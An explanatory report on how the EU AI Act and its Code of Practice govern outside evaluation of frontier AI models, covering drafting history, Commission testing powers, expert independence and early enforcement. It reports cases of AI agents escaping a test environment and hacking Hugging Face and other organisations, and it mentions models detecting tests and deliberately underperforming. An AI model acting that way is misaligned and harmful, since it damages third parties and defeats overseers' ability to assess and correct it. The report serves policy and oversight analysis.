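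An evaluator whom the provider has engaged should probably use the whistleblower tool to report a complaint. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to contractors as well as employees, shareholders and managers. It is less clear whether an unpaid researcher with free access counts as professionally connected to the provider and can therefore use it. A researcher whose application the provider rejected almost certainly doesn't, and would have to write to the AI Office in the ordinary way. Anonymity may also give evaluators little protection, because if only three people tested a model, the provider can guess who complained.

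An incident involving OpenAI shows how much outside knowledge of such events depends on who chooses to disclose them. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and also informed the AI Office (Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

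In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the case public in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit.

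The Code gives Signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the provider first has to decide that the breach is serious. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Someone judging a provider can partly make up for these gaps in reporting by comparing public accounts of incidents with the provider's Model Report. Each updated report must include a dated list of changes, so if no update follows a serious incident, it is worth asking the provider why.

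### The first requests and the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations (interview in Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

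In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the AI Office could ask how outsiders tested a released model but might have little power over a laboratory accident before release.

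The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later and could open formal investigations that month. No fine or formal decision on outside evaluation had become public by then.

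## When the Commission tests a model itself

Under the Code, providers choose their own testers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission itself test a general-purpose model, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint experts, and the provider has to give them access.

### How an evaluation begins

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. One is to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations. The AI Office can evaluate a model for this reason only if the information it gathered by requesting documents under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground applies to every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk.

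The other ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and it covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Office doesn't have to request documents first, so a provider can't resist by arguing that a further written question would have been enough, as it could if the AI Office were checking compliance.

An alert from the scientific panel is the most obvious reason to investigate, but the AI Office can also act without one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which governs the panel, requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert. The Commission set the panel's size at 60, so a full panel would need 31 votes. If the members lack evidence, one of them, with the support of at least a third of the panel, can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider.

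The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement. The Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. In this dialogue, the Office can learn which versions of the model exist before it asks for one, and the provider may be able to show that a less intrusive test would be enough.

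The formal request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for not complying. An evaluator or official who drafts a request should describe the purpose carefully, because the depth of access has to fit that purpose.

It is less clear how early the Commission can step in. Stan reported in August 2026 that it can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when evaluations can take place, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the July 2026 regulation allows interim measures that keep a model off the market, which suggests that the Commission has some power over unreleased models. A finished model with an announced release date is probably a better candidate for early testing than an experiment the company may never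 sell.

### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 supplies the detail. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the European Commission's regulation, access may include:

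- APIs and "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction with the model.

Under the regulation, access may also include, but is "not limited to", everything the provider's employees can use. The Code gives its evaluators much less access.

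Each kind of access lets testers check different things. With the weights, they can fine-tune the model. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check whether the safety filters described in a Model Report are running. The ability to modify the system's state could help when a model can detect that it is being tested. If testers find an internal pattern that accompanies this detection, they can weaken it during a run and see whether the model behaves worse.

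The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would rarely be justified in demanding source code to test whether a chatbot flatters teenagers, for example. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, so it can't meet the request with an account that is too slow to use.

The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (the number of requests the service can handle in a given time). These can determine whether a test is possible. The test of 1,000 runs that would take almost 21 days at ten requests a minute would take about two days at 100.

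Suppose that Birch's outside evaluator had received only the public version, for five days. The AI Office asks for more evidence about cyber offence, finds the answers insufficient, and decides to test Birch itself. Its decision might require:

- the helpful-only version through an API, at 100 requests a minute or more;
- the weights, on the provider's own machines, with permission to fine-tune a copy there;
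- activations, and the means to change them during a run;
- no logging of the testers' prompts or the model's answers;
- access within ten working days.

If the provider receives the decision on Friday 5 November 2027, the ten working days run from Monday 8 November to Friday 19 November. The provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, with reasons, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. The ten days are for opening access and don't limit how long the testing takes.

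The regulation lets the Commission have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. In the Birch example, the provider could probably still record how many requests arrived and whether anyone tried to copy the weights. It would have a much weaker case for storing the prompts, because it could use them to prepare the model for a repeat of the test.

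### Who tests on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can find experts in four ways. It can publish an open call with selection criteria, or use such a call to create a standing list from which it can later appoint people without another selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's public procurement rules.

A standing list would save time when a dangerous model is already on the market, since a new call would delay the test by weeks. Panel members are also available quickly, but the Commission has to check whether appointing one would compromise any task that member is already doing for the panel. If so, another member takes over the task. The panel's rules require a mix of technical and social expertise, including on fundamental rights and equality where appropriate, so the Commission can also choose evaluators who aren't engineers.

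Appointed experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is broader than the Code's definition, which covers only ties to the provider under test. When the Commission assesses independence, it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

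The second factor is odd because earlier work for the Commission doesn't make anyone dependent on an AI company. The factor might be meant to encourage rotation, but the regulation doesn't explain it.

None of these factors excludes an expert automatically. If an engineer left Birch's provider 14 months ago, the old contract falls outside the 12-month minimum, but the words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back. If a non-profit signed an access agreement with a rival company six months ago, the Commission must consider it, though an agreement that involves no money may not affect its judgement. A university laboratory that uses free computing from the provider is harder to classify. "Resources" could cover the computing, but the text refers to "shared" resources, and a donation isn't obviously shared.

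Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest, which should reveal such ties. It must cover any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise the expert's independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Experts must also remain independent throughout the appointment, keep sensitive information confidential and maintain suitable security.

A provider can object to an expert by sending "reasoned observations" that the expert fails the criteria in Article 92. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

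A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. It also doesn't expressly require the Commission to name the expert beforehand, although a provider needs to know who the expert is in order to comment. A provider with a specific concern, such as an expert's undisclosed dispute with the company, should send documents that prove it. A general complaint about the expert's published opinions is unlikely to succeed.

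### Why researchers cannot use this route for their own studies

Commission-appointed experts carry out evaluations "on its behalf". The Commission chooses the model, the purpose and the experts. A professor who wants to study bias in Birch can answer a call for experts, but can't apply under Article 92 for access to Birch's weights. If the Commission appointed the professor for a cyber evaluation, they would have to keep what they learned confidential and couldn't use the access to study bias.

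Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can apply for data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right for general-purpose models, so they have to rely on the post-release access that Signatories promise or on what companies offer voluntarily.

Researchers can still try to influence what the Commission tests. The scientific panel may hold a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders if at least three of its members ask for one. The Commission must publish the names of those who took part and the hearing's conclusions. A children's organisation with evidence that a model manipulates teenagers could present it there. The panel could then vote to issue an alert, and the AI Office could investigate. Each step depends on someone else's decision, so this is a slow way to get a model tested.

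### The consultation of March and April 2026

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft's wording, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives a shorter summary.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) set out the position of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The main industry responses came from CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet firms, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

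The sharpest disagreement was over how deep the Commission's access to a model may go. Uuk welcomed access to weights and infrastructure because tests through an API can miss deliberate underperformance, as METR had warned after testing o3. CCIA Europe called the access in the draft "unlimited" and wanted APIs to be preferred, with deeper access only as a last resort. It argued that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws.

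BSA wanted all references to weights removed. It argued that handing weights to third parties would contradict other rules, under which developers are increasingly expected to guard them closely. It also feared that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law would cite the EU's example and make the same demand. In its view, the AI Office could achieve its aims through a controlled API with an audit trail, joint testing or a secure environment where the developer keeps the model.

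BSA's security concerns are serious, but they are mostly about who holds a copy of the weights. Testers can examine and fine-tune the weights on the provider's machines without taking a copy. The regulation neither requires nor rules out this arrangement, so the Commission should specify it in its decisions unless a test needs a separate copy. BSA also objected that weights let someone fine-tune and repurpose a model, which it considered more than an assessment needs, but fine-tuning is one way testers look for hidden abilities.

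BSA's request to delete the reference to source code was less promising, because Article 92 itself names source code, and a Commission regulation could not have removed that power from the Act. BSA had a stronger case when it asked for the duty to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. Many providers distribute their models through cloud companies, and a provider that has published its weights may no longer host the model at all. The final text doesn't add this limit, but the Commission can hardly expect a provider to give access to a data centre that it neither owns nor controls.

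BSA also worried that the word "modify" would let officials change how a live model behaves. The final wording replaces the draft's unclear phrase "system state interaction with the model" and applies the power to the state "during interaction with the model". This better fits a change made within a test than a change to the service customers use.

Uuk supported the draft's position on logging because a provider that watched the Commission's tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and that switching them off could also breach data protection or financial rules. BSA argued that a provider without logs couldn't check whether the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose.

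The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that missing records could make it harder for the Commission to show what its testers had done, and so to justify measures against a provider. This is probably the best reason for an audit trail, but it doesn't require the provider to keep one. The Commission could record its own tests and, if it later proposed a fine, give the provider the relevant parts of the record.

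Both sides criticised the rules on experts. Uuk wanted a ban on current ties to any provider of general-purpose models, including research funding, computing, advisory roles and contracts. But Uuk proposed a looser rule on past ties until 2 August 2028, so that people could move straight from AI companies into evaluation while qualified candidates were scarce. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. Uuk also asked for public declarations covering three years and a 12-month ban on joining a provider after the appointment.

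CCIA Europe wanted providers to have a formal way to object to an expert, for instance over ties to a competitor. It also warned that one expert might evaluate several rivals and leak secrets between them. It opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel because the same people could raise an alert about a model and then test it. This concern about impartiality is reasonable, and the panel's rules only partly address it. They protect a member's current work for the panel from the effects of an appointment, but they don't require the Commission to exclude a member who voted for the alert.

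Uuk made three further requests about the tests. The regulation should expressly cover versions of the model without safeguards as well as the released version. It should provide for testing periods that match the model's complexity and risk, with extensions if the experts need them. And the Commission should have to publish a summary of its findings, with trade secrets removed.

BSA wanted the structured dialogue to be compulsory before any access request, and it wanted providers facing a fine to get an oral hearing. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gave the Commission no power to order interim measures against general-purpose models. Uuk wanted the Commission to still be able to order such measures after formal proceedings had opened.

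No rights group or specialist evaluator appears to have publicised a response to the Commission's consultation, although the consultation page may contain some. If none of them responded, nobody pressed the Commission on the questions that concern them most, such as when an evaluation of discrimination needs an equality expert, or whether an evaluator who works for the Commission can still get access from companies afterwards.

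### What changed between the draft and the final text

The table compares the two versions on the main disputed points. A match between a request and the final wording doesn't show that the request caused the change, because other people also commented and a committee of member states gave its opinion on the text.

| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 | Who got what they asked for |
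|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code, infrastructure | Included | Included | Uuk; not BSA |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the upper limit | Uuk; not CCIA Europe or BSA |
| Link to the purpose of the test | No explicit limit on the means of access | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives" | Industry in part; it wanted access to be necessary and proportionate |
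| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it | Uuk largely; industry wanted the clause deleted |
| Declaration of interest | Not required | Required, including close family | Uuk in part; no general duty to publish it |
| Provider's objection to an expert | No formal route | Reasoned observations | CCIA Europe in part |
| Experts from the scientific panel | Direct appointment allowed | Direct appointment allowed | Not CCIA Europe |
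| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not Uuk |
| Length of testing | No rule | No rule | Not Uuk |
| Published summary of findings | No rule | No rule | Not Uuk |
| Dialogue before an access request | Optional under the Act | Optional under the Act | Not BSA |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Before proceedings open | Neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe in part; it wanted at least four weeks |

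The Commission kept every kind of access the industry groups had opposed, but it gave providers a way to comment on experts and an extra week to defend themselves. It may also invite a provider to suggest other methods of sharing information in real time, which is close to the consultation CCIA Europe had requested.

Uuk's request about versions without safeguards was unsuccessful, but that may matter little in practice. If the provider's employees can use a helpful-only version, the Commission can ask for it too. If no such version exists, testers with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing.

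The missing rule on publication is more important. The Commission could test a model, find a serious danger, agree a remedy with the provider and never tell the public. The public may then know less about the Commission's test than about one by METR. The regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from publishing a summary that leaves out confidential information, but it doesn't require it to.

### How EU agencies for medicines and food choose experts

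Uuk compared the draft's independence rules with those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), two EU agencies that also judge products made by powerful companies. The table compares Uuk's account of the agencies with the final regulation.

| | Experts who test AI models | EMA | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Contracts over at least 12 months | Employment in the industry over three years | Interests over five years |
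| Ties covered | Ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources, contracts; declaration of other interests | Also consultancy and strategic advice, even without pay or a contract | Also investments, research funding, advisory bodies and intellectual property |
| Effect | The Commission takes them into account | Restrictions on serving as an expert | The expert must declare them |
| Public declarations | Required for members of the scientific panel only | Yes | Yes |

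The rules for AI experts are looser than the EMA's, mainly because they give the Commission more discretion and cover a shorter minimum period before appointment. Someone who left a drug company 14 months ago would still fall under the EMA's three-year restriction, while the Commission could appoint the engineer who left Birch's provider 14 months ago if it saw no problem.

One reason for the difference is that relatively few people have tested the most capable models, and many of them learned how at the companies that build them. A three-year ban could leave the Commission with experts who are independent but unable to find a model's hidden abilities. Uuk accepted this when proposing the transitional period.

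A shortage of experts doesn't justify keeping their declarations of interest secret, because publishing them excludes nobody. The rules for the scientific panel already require publication. The July 2026 regulation uses the panel's definition of a declaration but doesn't require publication, so an expert hired through procurement could evaluate a model without the public learning of a conflict of interest. The Commission could fix this without changing the law by requiring publication in its calls and contracts.

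The regulation also doesn't require experts who test a model for the Commission to report it if they later take a job with the provider or another company in the same market. It does require this of the outside lawyers and technical experts who work for a provider facing a fine, and who can see unredacted documents from the Commission's file. Their duty lasts for three years after the investigation. An expert who tested the model for the Commission could join the provider a month after the appointment ends, which Uuk's proposed 12-month ban was meant to prevent.

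### Use of the power by December 2026

No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. The Commission had gained access to some models, but it may not have used its legal power to do so, because companies can give access voluntarily.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model before the enforcement powers began, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers started in August. The EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

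The next day Regnier was more forceful. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, he told journalists that the Commission could evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

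In the autumn, the AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on subjects such as security and the monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office could test the models to check compliance. It could test them to investigate systemic risks without first finding the answers insufficient.

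The AI Office's small staff may be one reason for caution. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated that the enforcement team would have about 40 openings for contract staff in 2027, subject to the budget. That could roughly double the number of people available if all the posts were new and went to evaluation, but the call doesn't guarantee either.

### The contractors who build the Commission's tests

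The Commission had meanwhile hired outside organisations through a tender to prepare tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Four lots match the Code's four specified risks. The fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth software and cloud support for testing models that act as agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops to identify how harm could happen and what results should cause concern. They then adapt public tests and build new ones that are "private to the Commission", so companies can't train their models on the questions. The contractors also provide regular briefings on new models and incidents and, on request, carry out complex evaluations such as red teaming and human uplift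 studies.

The fifth lot is especially relevant to rights groups. The Commission doesn't have to accept a provider's decision that discrimination or another social harm is not a systemic risk of its model. If the Commission believes such a harm meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, it can investigate with its own tests.

Several contractors have announced their role or appeared in procurement records:

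| Risk | Organisations | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors | Threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models |
| Loss of control | METR and Epoch AI | Tools to help officials judge the risk |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor | Red teaming |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and partners | Risk models and tailored evaluations |

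FAR.AI expected the consortium's work to take three years (FAR.AI Staff, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The Irish Times reported on METR's and Epoch AI's contracts, which were awarded in late 2025 (*'You should freak out'*, 2026). Technopolis Group had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code. SecureBio had also won a contract to build biological tests for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may help the EU and the US compare results (SecureBio, 2026).

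If the six lots were equal and all lasted three years, each would have only about €500,000 a year. That could pay a few specialists, but large human uplift studies would use it up quickly. Philanthropy has filled some of the gap. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a grant for FAR.AI's manipulation tests for the AI Office, and another of $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month team working on the same subject. Private donors are therefore helping to pay for tests that a public authority may use against companies. The regulation's list of ties covers AI providers but not donors, so the Commission would have to find out whether a donor owns shares in an AI provider.

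Building a test for the Commission doesn't make an organisation an appointed expert, but the tender also covers evaluations on request, and the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission appoint experts through procurement. If the Commission asked METR to test an OpenAI model under Article 92, it would first have to consider METR's agreements with OpenAI and other companies. METR takes no payment from them for its evaluations but depends on their goodwill for access. The Commission would have to decide whether METR's experience outweighs that dependence, or whether METR should build the test and someone else run it.

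## How campaigners and companies tried to shape the Code, 2024 to 2025

The Code's draft of November 2024 called for outside testing of models with systemic risk before their release. The December draft limited this requirement to certain risks, and the March 2025 draft made outside testing the default again, with exemptions. The final text of July 2025 kept the default.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. Soder and Oueslati judged that compulsory outside assessment before release had "arguably proven the most contentious" measure.

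In the December and March drafts, the chairs added boxes explaining what they had changed and why. The boxes mention "providers" and "stakeholders" but no individual organisation, so readers can learn from them that companies as a group got a sentence changed, but not which company did. The final chapter has no such boxes. For the last round, outsiders can mostly only compare what people asked for with the final text.

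### November 2024: a broad promise

Under Sub-Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The sub-measure listed the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of who might do the testing, and it contained no exemptions.

The draft also did not define "sufficient", so a provider could have argued that one evaluator and one week were enough. The wider measure applied only "as appropriate". The chairs were still asking readers when outside assessment before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

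For models already released, the draft suggested giving researchers "sufficient access, resources, and assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity". The chairs left open when "research safe harbors" would be appropriate.

The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for the external audits the office proposed. Recital 114 mentions adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Companies later relied on this recital.

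### December 2024: outside testing for some risks only

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared on 19 December. Measure 16.1 was "limited to a subset of the systemic risks identified". A provider needed outsiders for a risk in only two situations:

- It could not provide sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly itself.

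Even then, it could rely on its own staff if a good-faith search for a qualified assessor failed.

Birch, the invented coding model, shows how much this could have excused. Suppose a rival's model already on sale breaks into half of the practice networks, while Birch breaks into 37 per cent. Birch's provider could have argued that its model added no risk to what was already on the market. If it also employed good hackers, it might not have needed outside evaluators for cyber offence.

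The chairs called this revision "a direct response to feedback". Providers had told them that the evaluation industry was too young for strict mandates, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure might become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants had asked for stricter rules than those in the November draft. The chairs' account is good evidence that company objections helped to narrow the commitment, though there may have been other reasons.

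This draft would have protected evaluators better than the final Code in one respect. When outsiders tested a model before release, the provider would have had to ensure "the ability to independently report results" and guarantee non-retaliation. The draft mentioned restrictions of model access in this context, which presumably meant that a provider could not punish an evaluator by cutting off its access. The March draft's measure on pre-release testing dropped this guarantee, and Appendix 3.5 of the final Code did not restore it.

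The December draft also expanded protections for researchers studying models after release. Providers of closed models were to create a "so-called safe harbour regime", including "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models". A list of potential performance indicators included access within 30 days of a formal request and freedom to publish 60 days after notifying the provider. The chairs dropped all such indicators in March, including the 30-day deadline for granting access.

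### March 2025: the default returns

The third draft of the Code came out on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to comment (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Measure II.11.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required models to undergo assessments "undertaken by independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified".

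A provider could still avoid this if its model was similarly safe or safer than another one, or "safely derived" from one. But the comparison was now much stricter, because the provider needed sufficient visibility into the other model's architecture, safeguards and capabilities. The draft assumed that a provider had this visibility only for its own models and fully open-source ones. Birch's provider could no longer have used a rival's closed model for the comparison. It would have had to compare Birch with its own Alder, and because of the hacking scores, it would have had to look for an outside evaluator.

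The same draft also made concessions to companies, and the chairs explained why. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, because participants still doubted that there were enough evaluators. Providers could reject evaluators who refused to protect trade secrets, a concern for some participants, even if nobody else qualified. The chairs also stopped naming the AI Office as a possible assessor after objections to its having a role before a model's release.

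Observers disagreed about whether this draft strengthened or weakened external evaluation. WITNESS complained of "a retreat from default third-party evaluation". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude" from outside assessment. The wording supports the Ada Lovelace Institute, at least compared with the December draft. WITNESS has a better case if the comparison is with the first draft, from November, which listed no exemptions. Küsters's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, found the role of external evaluations still unclear.

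A programme would give researchers free API credits and access to models, including "helpful-only or base models". Providers would "contribute to a legal and technical safe harbour regime". Participants had objected to the phrase "non-restrictive access" in the December draft, so the chairs specified that an API was enough and that providers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive model versions.

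### July 2025: what the last round changed

The final Code kept outside testing as the default for each systemic risk and dropped the separate exemption for safely derived models and the delayed start. The draft gave a public call of at least two weeks as an example of an adequate search for evaluators, and the final Code doubled this to 20 business days.

However, the outside evaluators' task became narrower. In March they were to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but by July they were only to "conduct model evaluations". An outside team can therefore fulfil the commitment by measuring how well Birch hacks, without judging whether the provider's safeguards and risk estimates are convincing as a whole.

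Some changes to the commitment on researchers' access after a model's release favoured researchers, and others favoured providers. Samwald and colleagues added access to chains of thought and dropped the rule that only non-commercial research qualified for free access. But they exempted similarly safe or safer models from the commitment, which the March draft had not done. They also let providers store and analyse researchers' results to reduce systemic risk, where the March draft had required express permission.

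The words "safe harbour" disappeared. Only the promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" remained from the March regime, and its conditions grew from four to five with a new one on public safety.

The final Code also changed the limit on delaying publication from the March draft's 30 days to 30 business days. A researcher who reported a flaw on Monday 4 October 2027 could have published on 3 November under the March draft but has to wait until 15 November under the final Code. Under the December indicator, the wait would have lasted until 3 December. The March draft allowed a longer delay only if disclosure would significantly increase systemic risks, while the final Code gives such an increase only as an example of when a longer delay may be "exceptionally necessary".

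| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | "a subset of the systemic risks" | "all systemic risks identified", with exemptions | Each systemic risk, with two exemptions |
| Search for an evaluator | No rule | "a good faith effort" | "best efforts", such as a two-week call | Early search, such as a call of 20 business days |
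| Researchers' access | "sufficient access" | "secure and non-restrictive access" | Free API credits, including for versions with fewer safeguards | "adequate free access", including chains of thought |
| Protection after release | "assurances of non-retaliation" | "so-called safe harbour regime" | "legal and technical safe harbour regime" | No "legal or technical retaliation" |
| Normal limit on delaying publication | None | 60 days, as a potential indicator | 30 days | 30 business days |

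### Rights groups and the list of risks

Most rights groups focused on which risks providers had to assess. This also affected outside testing, because evaluators' work depends on which risks the provider lists.

In December, the compulsory list had five entries, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Providers also had to consider other risks, including the spread of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In March, the chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list and put risks to fundamental rights in an appendix for "potential consideration".

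In spring 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals sent Commissioner Virkkunen a joint letter of protest, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included the children's rights organisation 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They warned that external assessments would be "limited in scope to those risks identified by GPAI model providers". Under that limit, a company could avoid external assessment of a risk by not identifying it.

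The letter answered three arguments for the change. One was that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks. The signers replied that all but one of the frameworks cited in the chairs' explainer failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse content meaningfully.

Another argument was that harm to rights arises when someone builds a product with a model, so the builder should test for it. The signers replied that pre-training and fine-tuning also affect these risks, and that the Act makes model providers responsible regardless of other companies' duties. Their position is plausible for discrimination, because an evaluator can give a model on its own 1,000 job applications, change only the names and compare the rankings. But such a test can't measure how many people are harmed, because that depends on how employers use the model.

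The hardest dispute was over the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The chairs read this as excluding much ordinary discrimination. The signers called that reading flawed, noting that the Act also lets the Commission designate a model because of its impact, and that the definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. They don't really explain what "specific" would mean on their own reading. The chairs' narrower approach was defensible, though it left serious harms to the provider's judgement.

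The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was unusual among rights groups in making detailed requests about evaluators. In its comments on the first draft, it asked for "accredited, conflict-free third-party evaluators", periodic independent assessments throughout a model's life, and safe harbours for research. It also wanted "fundamental rights violations at scale" added to the list of systemic risks. By the third draft, its main concerns were the optional treatment of rights risks, which it called "unacceptable", and transparency and copyright. It no longer made a separate point about outside testing.

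The final Code partly reversed this change. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when deciding what else belongs on it. Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits, welcomed the text's coverage of a wider variety of systemic risks, including risks to rights. WITNESS still wanted a stronger duty of outside evaluation but welcomed the clearer definition. It also praised the Code for requiring regular third-party audits, though the text does not go that far.

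### Safety and governance groups and the duty to test

AI safety and governance groups focused more on the testing commitment itself. In a 2025 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Future of Life Institute declares a single aim, to have the Code require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

Soder and Oueslati made the fullest argument against relying on internal testing, nine days after the third draft of the Code. They compared it to companies writing their own exams and grading themselves, and cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases where profit and conflicts of interest had undermined safety assurance. They also argued that AI testing leaves assessors unusual discretion over methods, so a biased assessor has many ways to influence the result.

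Campaigners' best-known comparison was with syringes and boilers, which EU law already subjects to third-party assessment. The comparison is a good argument that outside checks are not unusual, but it is a weaker guide to what they should involve, because AI evaluators often lack the settled standards that boiler inspectors apply and have to invent the test.

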